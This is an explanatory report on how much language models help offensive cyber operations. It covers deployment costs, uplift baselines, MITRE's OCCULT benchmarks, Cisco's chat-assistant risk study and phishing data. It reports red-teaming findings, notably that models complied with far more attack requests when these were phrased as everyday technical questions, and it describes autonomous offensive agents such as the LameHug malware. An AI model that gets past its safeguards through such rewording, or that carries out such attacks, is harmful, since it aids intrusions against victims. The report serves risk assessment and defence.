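# Deployment costs and the real-world uplift of language models for offensive cyber operations

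## What deployment cost and uplift mean

An offensive cyber operation is a planned effort to break into, spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's computer systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help by writing and correcting code, explaining software flaws, translating documents and drafting deceptive emails. With the right tools attached, they can also run commands on other machines. How much this changes real attacks depends partly on deployment cost and uplift. Deployment cost is the money, computing, engineering work, expertise and access an attacker needs to use a model in an operation, plus the risk of detection. Uplift is the gain in success, speed or scale that an attacker gets from using the model instead of other available means.

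Much of the evidence on what models can do comes from tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player must find a hidden string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is a larger simulated network for practising or testing attack and defence. A high score on either shows that a model succeeded under the tester's conditions. The tester chose the target, set up the software around the model, paid for the computing and normally made sure that a way in existed. Risk depends on who else can reproduce those conditions, how often they would do so, and what damage would follow.

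*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco (2025), frames this in terms of ordinary risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives some evidence of frequency, since attackers are unlikely to rely on a model that fails at the task. It doesn't show whether attackers would find the model cheap and practical enough to adopt, or what they would achieve with it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly divides cyber misuse into what a model can do, who might misuse it and in what environment.

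The tests also have narrower faults. *OCCULT*, an evaluation framework from the US research organisation MITRE (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), objects to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model that stalls one step from the end the same zero as one that never started. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research institute RAND (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), calls for tests with active defenders, because the usual targets do nothing to stop the model.

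### How an attack proceeds and who carries it out

The trade outlet SC Media quoted the MITRE researchers as writing that offensive cyber operations at scale had often required highly educated operators, multidisciplinary teams, mature processes for choosing targets and developing tools, and a well-resourced sponsor.

Intruders commonly get in by exploiting a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system's design, code or setup. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet. Intruders also use social engineering, which means deceiving the people who use the system, for example with phishing emails that ask for a password. Many attacks combine both methods.

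Getting in is only part of the job. An attack chain is the sequence of stages that an attack must pass through, and Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, work with a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin:

1. Reconnaissance: research on the target.
2. Weaponization: preparation of the malicious code or file.
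3. Delivery: getting it to the victim.
4. Exploitation: using a flaw or a person's mistake to make it run.
5. Installation: establishing a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: opening a channel for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: theft, disruption or whatever else the attacker came for.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of behaviour seen in real attacks, is more detailed. It lists tactics, which are goals such as gaining initial access, and the techniques attackers have used to achieve each one.

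Because the stages of an attack depend on one another, help with one stage can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of getting through each of six stages and a 10 per cent chance of getting through a seventh. If the chances are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 7 per cent of the time. A model that guaranteed success at the six easy stages would raise that to 10 per cent. A model that only raised the chance at the hard stage from 10 to 30 per cent would raise it to about 22 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call such a hard stage a bottleneck and describe its cost in terms of time, effort, knowledge and scalability. They think the main danger from advanced AI comes from lowering the cost of stages that used to be costly.

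Threat actors, the people and groups who attempt such operations, differ in motive. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) lists states with geopolitical aims, criminals after money, hacktivists with a cause, terrorist groups, thrill-seekers, and disgruntled insiders who already have access. Threat actors differ at least as much in skill and resources. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) divided them into three tiers in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024). The top tier is highly capable states with strong skills in both AI and cyber operations. The middle tier is other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups, which have the cyber skills but face some limits on resources. The lowest tier is less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists.

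*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) defines a finer scale, from OC1, an amateur attempt, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable institutions. An OC5 operation may have about 1,000 experts working on it for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. A model that greatly expands what an OC1 attacker can do may be of little interest to an OC5 attacker, and the reverse also holds.

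### What an attacker has to pay for

How the work is divided between person and model determines who bears much of the cost. Kouremetis and colleagues distinguish three modes of use. In knowledge assistance, the model advises and a person carries out every step. In co-orchestration, the model works alongside other software and helps to choose and direct the steps. In autonomous operation, the model plans and acts towards a goal without a person directing it.

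All three require access to a model and the computing to run it. An attacker can pay to use a commercial model, which costs little up front but exposes the attacker to the developer's refusals, monitoring, account bans and limits on access to the strongest systems. Refusals take up time even when the model answers a later request, and in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues treat them as reducing the user's efficiency. The attacker can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, but then has to find the hardware and keep the system working. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the NCSC expected most threat groups to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models, and only states with enough money, data and expertise to develop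 AI's full potential in advanced operations.

To act rather than only advise, a model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and its tools together make an agent, which can act, see the result and act again. In early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that agents often needed custom scaffolding and "immense skill to build". Agents have since become much easier to deploy, because developers now offer coding agents with a general-purpose scaffold included. By June 2026 the hurdle that Sperisen and colleagues still saw for non-technical users was installing and running one. The scaffold also makes test scores harder to interpret, because an attacker might use a different one from the tester's, and a better one could get more out of the same model.

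The cost of operator expertise is harder to estimate. An operator has to pick a target worth attacking, break the work into tasks and recognise wrong answers. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of agents on a test network, likens the agents to junior operators who follow explicit instructions, and writing good instructions takes knowledge of the work. Skill in using AI also matters. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who run experiments on how AI affects human performance. One expected little gain for a person who had never used generative AI, but possibly a good deal for the same person after six months of learning.

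Testers also give the model its target, often with a description of the task. Real attackers have to find out what systems the victim runs, which accounts matter and where they might first gain access. This information becomes outdated as people change passwords and install fixes, and much of it is useless against the next victim.

Models also make mistakes, and finding those mistakes takes work. *Autonomous Adversary* describes agents that needed several attempts to get a command right, moved on to the next step when the evidence was inconclusive, or planned extensively before making any verified progress. The attacker must either have a person check the output or pay for the wasted attempts.

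A failed attempt in a test wastes little besides computing, but in a real operation it may alert the victim, who can fix the vulnerability, trace the intruder or warn others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports the NCSC's observation that the attack activity of current models tends to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A model developer who notices the misuse can also close the account, which halts the work until the attacker finds another way to run a model. A group that depends on staying hidden for months may care more about these risks, which a computing bill doesn't include, than about money.

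Some of these costs arise once and others return with every attempt. The scaffold, the hardware and the time spent learning to use a model are largely one-off. Computing, error checking and the risk of detection recur, while research on the target recurs with each new victim. If *F* stands for the one-off costs and *c* for the cost of an attempt, then *n* attempts cost *F* + *nc*, or *F*/*n* + *c* each. Say that a scaffold takes $40,000 of labour and each attempt costs $200. A single attempt then costs $40,200, but across 1,000 attempts the average is $240. A free scaffold would remove nearly the whole expense for the attacker who tries once, and only a sixth of it for the one who tries a thousand times. (Cost per success is a different figure: total spending divided by the number of successful attempts, with the failures included.)

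Attackers can also share one-off costs. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to offer AI-enabled tools "as a service", so that one group does the engineering and its customers pay a fee. The cost of building such a tool may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of using one.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

Paskov and colleagues describe uplift studies as measuring how much access to a model changes people's performance on a task, compared with what the same people would have done without it (the counterfactual). Researchers therefore need to specify the counterfactual as carefully as the model.

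Suppose a novice gets into 30 of 100 practice systems with a model's help. The same novice would have got into 2 with no tools, 12 with web search and 27 with free attack software. The model's uplift is then 28, 18 or 3 percentage points, depending on the baseline. The comparison with attack software is realistic because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security observes that hacktivists and thrill-seekers often rely on widely available tools that take little technical skill, and that illegal online markets sell more tools. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask evaluators to measure both what attackers could do without AI and how a model compares with the tools those attackers may already use.

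Baselines for measuring uplift vary. Some of the experiments that Paskov and colleagues discuss gave the control group basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others provided human experts or alternative software. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. One AI developer's safety threshold uses a more demanding comparison, "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the developer for never defining "material". The same model could produce a large change from Murray and colleagues' baseline and still fall short of the developer's threshold.

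Baselines also change as new models are released. If the control group may use last year's model, each new release can look like a small step even when several releases together make a large difference. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Giving the control group no AI avoids the problem, but fewer and fewer attackers work that way. No single baseline seems right for every purpose. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to the models and tools already in circulation, whereas a government planning its defences has more use for the total change since before AI.

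### Success, speed, scale and the number of attackers

Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Murray and colleagues divide risk into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Multiplying these gives the expected annual loss. In a hypothetical case where 100 actors make 10 attempts each, 5 per cent succeed and each success does $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Doubling any one factor doubles the loss, and raising all four by half multiplies it by about five.

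Uplift in success is the most familiar kind, but proportional gains can mislead when the starting rate is low. An attacker whose success rate rises from 1 to 4 per cent succeeds four times as often but still fails 96 per cent of the time. The NCSC's 2024 assessment marked some of the gains it expected for novices as "from low base" for this reason. Murray and colleagues also describe "target uplift", the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better defended victims. This can increase the damage from each success even if the success rate doesn't change.

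Speed matters most when attacker and defender are in a race. By May 2025, according to the NCSC, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, so an attacker who takes a week may find it already fixed. Working faster also leaves time for more attempts, so speed can increase scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations.

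The number of capable actors is separate from their average skill. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes that AI leads less-skilled people to attempt difficult intrusions, and that most of them fail. Suppose 1,000 attempts a year succeed at a rate of 5 per cent, and newcomers add another 1,000 that succeed at 1 per cent. Successful attacks rise from 50 to 60 even though the average success rate drops from 5 to 3 per cent, so a study that tracked only the success rate would miss the increase.

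The number of attackers may become a poor guide to the number of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the extra attacks as a fraction of the existing number, but acknowledges that this could stop being accurate under full autonomy, when a single actor might launch orders of magnitude more attempts than human operators could. Computing power, money and defenders' ability to detect attacks would then limit the number of attempts.

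## How MITRE's OCCULT framework separates three uses of a model

MITRE's researchers started the OCCULT project in spring 2024. Two of them explain in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that models trained for hacking were coming out, but few evaluations covered what attackers could do with them. The team presented early results that summer at Black Hat, a security conference. In *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2024) summed up the usual answer to whether a given model is a threat as "Well maybe but probably not". They attributed this answer to tests that gave models open-ended hacking challenges to solve alone. Off-the-shelf models of the time mostly failed these tests, but Kouremetis and colleagues argued that an attacker might still adapt or guide the same models to carry out particular techniques.

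The framework that Kouremetis and colleagues published in February 2025 classifies each test on three dimensions: the area of offensive work it covers, the way someone uses the model, and the reasoning the task demands. The second dimension separates knowledge assistance, co-orchestration and autonomous operation. Other researchers have made similar distinctions. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta tested its Llama 3 model as a "copilot" for human attackers separately from its ability to attack alone. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) divides models into augmented assistants, autonomous attackers and hybrids, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has six levels, which its author adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. The MITRE team went further by assigning a use to every test, so readers can tell what kind of help each score measures.

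### Who plans, who acts and who checks

Security testers used automated tools long before language models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how human experts traditionally made the strategic, tactical and operational decisions, while scanners and similar programs followed fixed rules. A language model can take over some of those decisions as well as some of the labour.

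Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* names Caldera, MITRE's program for imitating known attackers on a network, as an example of software for co-orchestration. In practice, the three uses differ roughly as follows.

| | Knowledge assistance | Co-orchestration | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans | The person, with advice from the model | The person and the model share it | The model, towards a goal the person sets |
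| Who acts | The person | Other software or the person, partly at the model's direction | The model, through its tools |
| Who checks for errors | The person, at every step | The person at chosen points, and the software where it reports a failure | Mainly the model; the person may see only the result |
| What has to exist beforehand | Access to a chatbot | Suitable software and a working connection to the model | A scaffold that lets the model act, remember and recover from mistakes |
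| What skill the operator needs | Enough to carry out each step and recognise bad advice | Knowledge of the software and of when to overrule the model | Enough to choose a goal and judge the result, plus engineering skill if no scaffold is available |
| What limits scale | The person's working hours | The number of decisions that need a person | Computing, money and detection |

For example, a company might hire a security tester to find out which of its 300 office computers run software that the manufacturer no longer supports. With knowledge assistance, the tester asks the model how to recognise an unsupported version, then runs the company's inventory program and reads the records. At two minutes a computer, this takes ten hours. With co-orchestration, the inventory program passes its records to the model, which sorts the clear cases and selects machines for the program to query again.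 The tester spends an hour settling the 30 doubtful cases. In autonomous operation, the tester spends 15 minutes stating the goal, listing the computers that the company has agreed to include and reading the final report.

Some of the time saved is time the tester would have spent checking. If the model misreads three of the 300 version numbers, a tester who goes through every record has a fair chance of noticing, but one who sees only the report has almost none. Checking 30 machines at random would take another hour and have only about a 27 per cent chance of including at least one of the three errors.

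Designers of offensive agents have mostly accepted this loss of supervision. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classes 39 of 47 offensive research systems as highly autonomous, acting largely without human approval. Defensive systems are much more likely to keep a person in the loop. The offensive agents fail mainly by making planning errors and losing track of what they have already learned. A supervisor with some experience could probably catch many of these failures.

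Attention and money limit how many jobs an operator can complete. With *H* hours available and *h* hours of attention per job, the operator can finish at most *H*/*h* jobs. A budget *B* and a running cost *c* per job limit the total to *B*/*c*, and the lower limit applies. In a 40-hour week, the tester in the example would have time for 4 jobs with knowledge assistance, 40 with co-orchestration and 160 with an autonomous agent. If the agent costs $20 a job and the budget is $2,000, the tester can afford only 100 jobs. Adding the hour of spot checks to each job lowers the total to 32, because attention is again the lower limit.

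Gianpaolo Russo, who co-wrote the OCCULT paper, described the same limit to Infosecurity Magazine as "human attention bottlenecks". Russo expected autonomous agents to remove them, so that operators could work at a strategic level across many targets at once. Criminals could stop supervising each step sooner than professional testers, because they don't have to give anyone an accurate report. They may accept that most attempts fail unchecked, as long as the failures waste few resources and don't expose them. A spy who has one important target and needs to stay hidden has much more reason to keep supervising the agent.

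### Areas of work and reasoning power

OCCULT's capability areas follow the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. A test might cover credential access (obtaining passwords and similar secrets), privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions on a system), or lateral movement (going from one computer in a network to another). A defender can look up results for the areas that matter most for a particular network, which an overall score for "hacking" wouldn't allow.

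Reasoning power covers planning, perceiving the environment, creating or changing actions, and generalising. All four come up in the search for unsupported software. The model plans when it chooses to check the inventory before querying individual machines. It perceives the environment when it infers that a computer hasn't answered because it is switched off. If the usual query fails, the model may need to change it or find another way to get the information. It generalises if it can do the same job at another company, where the computers have different names and the records are in another format.

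How much of this the model needs depends on its use. An adviser needs little perception, because the person looks at the screen and describes what is there, but an autonomous agent has to notice for itself when something has gone wrong. This is why the researchers, quoted by SC Media, wrote that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient". Their own first three benchmarks still leaned towards knowledge. The 2024 slides class two as knowledge assistance, one as co-orchestration and none as autonomous operation.

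### What the three benchmarks measured

The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) is a multiple-choice exam. A specialist in red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission) wrote a scenario, and software changes details such as usernames and network addresses so that a model can't simply repeat memorised answers. The 2024 slides by Kouremetis and colleagues describe a scenario that involves all 14 ATT&CK tactics. Models answered about 70 per cent of its questions correctly on average.

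By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had become the first model to score above 90 per cent. Cyber Security News reports that it scored 100 per cent on a 30-question version and 91.8 per cent on a 183-question version, or about 168 correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.2 per cent, or about 156. Models did worst on two techniques for obtaining passwords, where they averaged below 50 per cent.

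These scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to the strength of today's models. They also leave out much of what an attacker would have to spend. DeepSeek-R1 has 685 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even at one byte each, they would take up about 685 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Cyber Security News reports that DeepSeek-R1 took 31 minutes to answer and GPT-4o took 8 seconds, and suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was unsuited to real-time work.

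TACTL tests whether a model recognises a sensible answer when given a description of the situation and a list of options. An operator asking for advice has to describe the situation and has no such list, so TACTL only partly tests even knowledge assistance. It also involves no human user, so it doesn't measure how much a correct answer would help. A correct answer helps little if the user is a novice who can't carry it out or an expert who already knew it.

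The researchers used the BloodHound equivalency test to compare models with BloodHound, an open-source program that maps possible routes of attack through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in a company network. They generated artificial company data and ran 12 of BloodHound's standard queries on it. They then gave each model plain-language descriptions of the same queries, had it extract the answers from the data, and counted how many items its answers shared with BloodHound's. According to Cyber Security News, Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, found 52.5 per cent of the high-value targets and scored 35 per cent on a more complex query. GBHackers' *MITRE Releases OCCULT Framework to Address AI Security Challenges* (2025) reports 60 per cent on simple tasks for Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral. Cyber Security News gives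 the same figure for that model on TACTL, so one of the two outlets may have confused the tests.

Comparing the model with BloodHound comes close to measuring uplift, because an attacker could use BloodHound instead. On these figures the uplift was negative, since an attacker who wanted such a map was better off with BloodHound. The model was also expensive to use this way, because each query took about 32,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which developers usually charge. However, the researchers treated BloodHound's answer as the truth, so a model could at best match it, and would get no credit for finding a real route that BloodHound had missed. The test also didn't let the model run BloodHound and interpret the output, as a practical operator would probably do.

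CyberLayer is a simulation in which the model has to act. It generates networks with different layouts, users, files and firewall rules, and offers more than 60 actions modelled on real tools. Marissa Dotter, another OCCULT author, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team wanted it to be indistinguishable from a real command line. CyberLayer records everything that happens, so researchers can see whether a model reached its goal, how it did so, and how much evidence it left behind.

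In the scenario with the most detailed results, a model had to get from one simulated computer to another. Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1 70B needed 8 steps and left 32 artifacts, or traces of activity, while Cohere's Command R+ needed 34 steps and left 200. Command R+ left more traces mainly because it took more steps, though it also averaged nearly 6 traces per step, compared with 4 for Llama. GBHackers reports that agents choosing actions at random took 130 steps.

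Llama did far better than the random agents, which are a useful baseline. But the random agents also succeeded eventually, which suggests that the scenario tolerated many mistakes. An intruder who tried 130 random actions in a well-monitored company would be unlikely to get that far. The scenario covered one movement inside a network, with the intruder already there and the goal given. It can show that a model adapts to what it sees and works efficiently, but not that the model would have found a way in, chosen a valuable target or survived a defender's response.

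### Knowledge, planning and action

Results on one of the three benchmarks can't substitute for results on another. In their abstract, Kouremetis and colleagues report DeepSeek-R1's 90 per cent score on multiple-choice questions, but they describe progress in CyberLayer for the Llama and Mixtral families. If a model chose the right action as often as DeepSeek-R1 chose the right answer, 91.8 per cent of the time, and couldn't correct mistakes, it would complete ten steps without an error about 43 per cent of the time and twenty steps about 18 per cent of the time. A good agent would do better, because agents can often see that a command has failed and try again. The figures still show that recovery matters a great deal, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test it. *CyScenarioBench*, a later benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, tests recovery and the ability to choose between branching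 courses of action.

Capability is also confused with autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines capability as how well an agent performs on tests, and autonomy as how far it acts without the user's involvement. An agent can be high in one and low in the other, such as a very strong agent that waits for approval at every step. Most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks.

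The division into three uses does not separate who makes the plan from who carries it out. These differed in LameHug, malware that Ukraine's national computer emergency team revealed in July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine attributes it to APT28, a Russian hacking group. The malware sent task descriptions in ordinary language to an open-weight model, which turned them into commands, and then ran those commands. This resembled autonomy in that no person approved the commands, but Russo said that the operation had no "intelligent control" because the human operators had scripted all of it in advance and the model handled only low-level work. Co-orchestration is the best fit, although the operators had done their part before the attack began. Russo called the campaign "fairly primitive", and the MITRE team had already built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory.

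Some evidence suggests that a human plan still helped agents in 2026. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues tested agents in two lateral-movement scenarios. The agents worked fully autonomously, drew up their own plan first, or followed a plan written by an expert. They had the highest completion rates with the expert's plan, though the paper describes these findings as preliminary. This matters for deployment costs because expertise can remain valuable after the expert stops typing commands, and an expert can share a single plan with people who couldn't have written it.

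The reverse is also possible, with the model planning and a person carrying out the steps. Irregular points out that a model able to manage a multi-stage operation could guide a minimally skilled user through all of it. Under OCCULT this is knowledge assistance, because a person performs each action, but the person no longer needs the skill that the table above assigns to that use. A benchmark that groups a beginner following a strong model's instructions with an expert looking up a forgotten command would hide how different the two uses are.

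Agent products have since blurred the boundary between co-orchestration and autonomous operation. When operators had to build their own scaffolds, moving from one use to the other took obvious effort. Ready-made coding agents have removed much of that effort, and such agents have solved the hacking challenges that Sperisen and colleagues set them. Depending on how the user sets it, the same product can answer a question, wait for approval before each command or work alone for hours. Its role can also change during a job. *Defining AI Agents* describes a user who acts only as an "approver" and steps in when the agent meets an obstacle it can't get past. The label "autonomous" seems fair if this happens once in an operation, but not if it happens every ten minutes, because the operator is then doing much of the work.

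CyberLayer was already hard to classify. The 2024 slides list it under co-orchestration, but according to the same slides, the models received no guidance in the lateral-movement scenario. The model planned and acted towards a goal by itself, though only for one part of an attack. The team presumably chose the label because the simulation supplied a prepared set of actions. By that reasoning, nearly every current agent would count as co-orchestration, since nearly all come with tools that somebody else built.

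Supporting software can change test results enough to upset a ranking. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the US consulting firm Booz Allen of nine American and nine Chinese models. To find out what a model could do by itself, the firm gave each one a machine from which to issue commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or supporting software. Only Claude Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, completed the whole intrusion. As the article's title indicates, the ranking no longer held once inexpensive software was added. Anthropic likewise reports that models carried out multistage attacks on simulated networks when researchers gave them a tool layer called Incalmo. A ranking of bare models is a poor guide to what attackers can do, because attackers have no reason to leave the software out, though it may still help a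 developer compare its own releases. Shing-hon Lau of the SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2024 that evaluators should stop testing the model alone and instead test the larger system that contains it, or how much it improves a person's work.

Anthropic expects that scaffolds, the software actors build around a model, will increasingly set the dangerous actors apart. A general-purpose agent has become cheap for everybody, so it may no longer distinguish one attacker from another, but a system that links the stages of an attack reliably, against many targets and without attracting attention, may still take skill to build. Anthropic adds that MITRE ATT&CK, the source of OCCULT's capability areas, doesn't yet cover running an attack chain autonomously or changing course in real time. A model that used only familiar techniques but coordinated them without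 human help would therefore look unremarkable in those areas, and evaluators would have to detect the change through OCCULT's tests of use and reasoning power.

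## Cisco's risk assessment of chat assistants

Knowledge assistance is the least demanding of the uses that Kouremetis and colleagues distinguish. By 2024, model developers were reporting that attackers used chatbots this way, to answer technical questions and correct code. Lukošiūtė and Swanda used knowledge assistance as the test case for their argument that a capability score doesn't measure risk. The models they tested answered almost every question and got a third to a half of the answers right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk moderate, although someone who saw only those scores might have called it high.

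*(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance* (Lukošiūtė, 2024), a blog post, describes a test built at Robust Intelligence, which Cisco then acquired. The post gives two reasons for distrusting earlier tests. Some simulated attackers poorly. One team would conclude that a model couldn't do a task, and another team would then get top scores on the same benchmark with better supporting software. Other tests may have simulated attacks that criminals had little reason to attempt.

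### From a hazard to a risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda apply the steps of ordinary risk assessment separately to each hazard, meaning each concrete way to misuse a model. Researching a victim, finding flaws in a program and running a whole attack are three such hazards.

The estimate of how often attackers would misuse the model depends on test scores and four factors that affect adoption. Cost reduction matters most to attackers who want money. Scaling appeals to both criminals and states because software can target many victims at once. Accessibility matters to opportunists with little experience, who need a tool that hides the technical details. Attackers also care about evading defences, and are more likely to adopt a tool if it gets them caught no more often than their current methods do.

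Three more factors determine the consequences. The harm is greater if the capability appeals to actors who are both highly skilled and intent on serious damage. It is also greater if the attack is new, because existing defences may not stop it, or if the capability lets people carry out attacks they previously lacked the skill for.

The framework has no weights or formula, so its result is a judgement, unlike those of the numerical risk models that other researchers have built. Its factors also overlap. A tool that is easy to use counts under both accessibility, because more people would use it, and the broader attacker base, because there would be more attackers. An assessor who treated these as independent reasons for concern would count the same new attackers twice.

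### What the models got right

Existing tests were poorly suited to evaluating chat assistance. Many required the model to solve long challenges alone. Others used crude requests that no working attacker would put to a chatbot, or had no reference answer, so nobody could tell whether the reply would have helped.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests for help with individual techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, phrased as everyday technical questions, and a second version of each that revealed the malicious purpose. They ran both versions five times on each of three models from 2024 and counted how often each model complied, meaning that it didn't refuse. For the everyday versions, they also counted correct answers. They automated the grading, either by searching for expected pieces of text or by running the model's code in an isolated environment.

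| Model | Complied with the openly malicious version | Complied with the everyday version | Answered the everyday version correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

On 40 blatantly criminal requests from an older benchmark, the same models complied only 8 to 34 per cent of the time. Tests that rely on such requests therefore overstate how well refusals protect against misuse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals can't prevent this kind of help, because system administrators and programmers ask the same questions for legitimate reasons.

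Wrong answers limited the help far more than refusals did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 7 of the 100 everyday requests and answered about 55 correctly, which leaves about 38 wrong answers. Better general knowledge would turn many of those into useful answers without any change in the model's safeguards.

The scores are imprecise. The standard errors for accuracy are four points or less, but they only measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. With 100 questions, the choice of questions adds an uncertainty of about five points. Claude's three-point lead over GPT-4 therefore means little, though Gemini's deficit is probably real. Text matching may also have marked some good answers as wrong. In a blog post, Lukošiūtė advises readers to interpret the results with "many many grains of salt".

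Of the benchmark's 100 requests, 23 concerned evading defences and 18 concerned keeping access to a system, but none concerned initial access or lateral movement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda left out techniques that depend heavily on a particular target and those that software couldn't grade. The benchmark therefore mostly covers what an intruder does on a machine after getting in, which may not be the hardest stage of an attack.

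### Why they judged the risk moderate

Cisco assessed the risk of a person asking a chatbot for help with an attack through its ordinary interface. The benchmark results suggested that the help would be right about half the time, but this estimate was less certain because real attackers might ask about things the benchmark didn't cover.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then assessed the adoption factors. They judged that a chatbot would make an attacker somewhat faster and help with learning, but wouldn't save much money or allow attacks on many victims at once. It would lower the barrier to entry moderately, since someone with basic knowledge could learn a known technique sooner, but a complete novice still couldn't carry out an attack from start to finish. They saw no reason to expect it to change an attacker's chance of evading defences.

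The profile of the actors was the only impact factor that pointed towards greater concern, because Google had reported use by state-backed groups. The chatbot sped up existing techniques without making new ones possible. It added few new attackers, because users already needed technical knowledge. Overall, many kinds of attacker would use the chatbot, and it would help each of them a little.

The judgement about novices is the weakest step because the benchmark had no human users. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred what a novice could do with the answers, whereas RAND has since run trials with people. Small gains can also add up when many attackers get them. If 10,000 attackers each made 10 per cent more attempts, the effect would equal that of 1,000 additional attackers.

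Criminals' own discussions mostly support the judgement. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. People who could already program saved time by using chatbots instead of searching the web for error messages and copying code from elsewhere. Novices found chatbots of little use compared with the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. Some users explained that a person who doesn't understand code can't tell which part has broken or ask the chatbot to fix it. The forums are open to anyone, though, so Hughes and colleagues couldn't see what closed groups and states were doing.

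### Why cheap text brought no surge in phishing

Phishing shows how a strong capability can have little visible effect. Emails written by a language model seem to meet all four adoption factors: they are cheap, anyone can produce them, a criminal can produce thousands, and fluent text may get past filters. Yet phishing complaints to the FBI's complaint centre fell by about half a per cent between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The centre received 300,497 complaints in 2022, according to Security Management's *U.S. Internet Crime Complaint Losses Reach Highest Point in Five Years*, and 298,878 in 2023, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

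Lukošiūtė and Swanda also looked at counts of phishing attacks from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. Attacks increased until the spring of 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which APWG attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited the number of attacks. Phishers also need websites to send victims to, and many attacks stopped when free domain names disappeared, even though text had become cheap to produce.

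They suggest that tests of persuasive writing may also measure the wrong skill. The researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and they waste no time on the rest. A more convincing email would not help these scammers.

The Freenom episode is weaker evidence than it first appears because APWG counts phishing websites rather than emails. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) explains that criminals may advertise a single site through thousands of customised links. The count would probably fall when free domain names vanished, whether or not emails were hard to write. It could also stay level while criminals sent more emails, or better ones.

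Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the rival explanation that criminals were slow to adopt the technology. If so, phishing should have risen gradually in later years.

| Year | Phishing complaints to the FBI | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint | Phishing attacks counted by APWG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 | – |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 | 3.76 million |
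| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 | 3.8 million |

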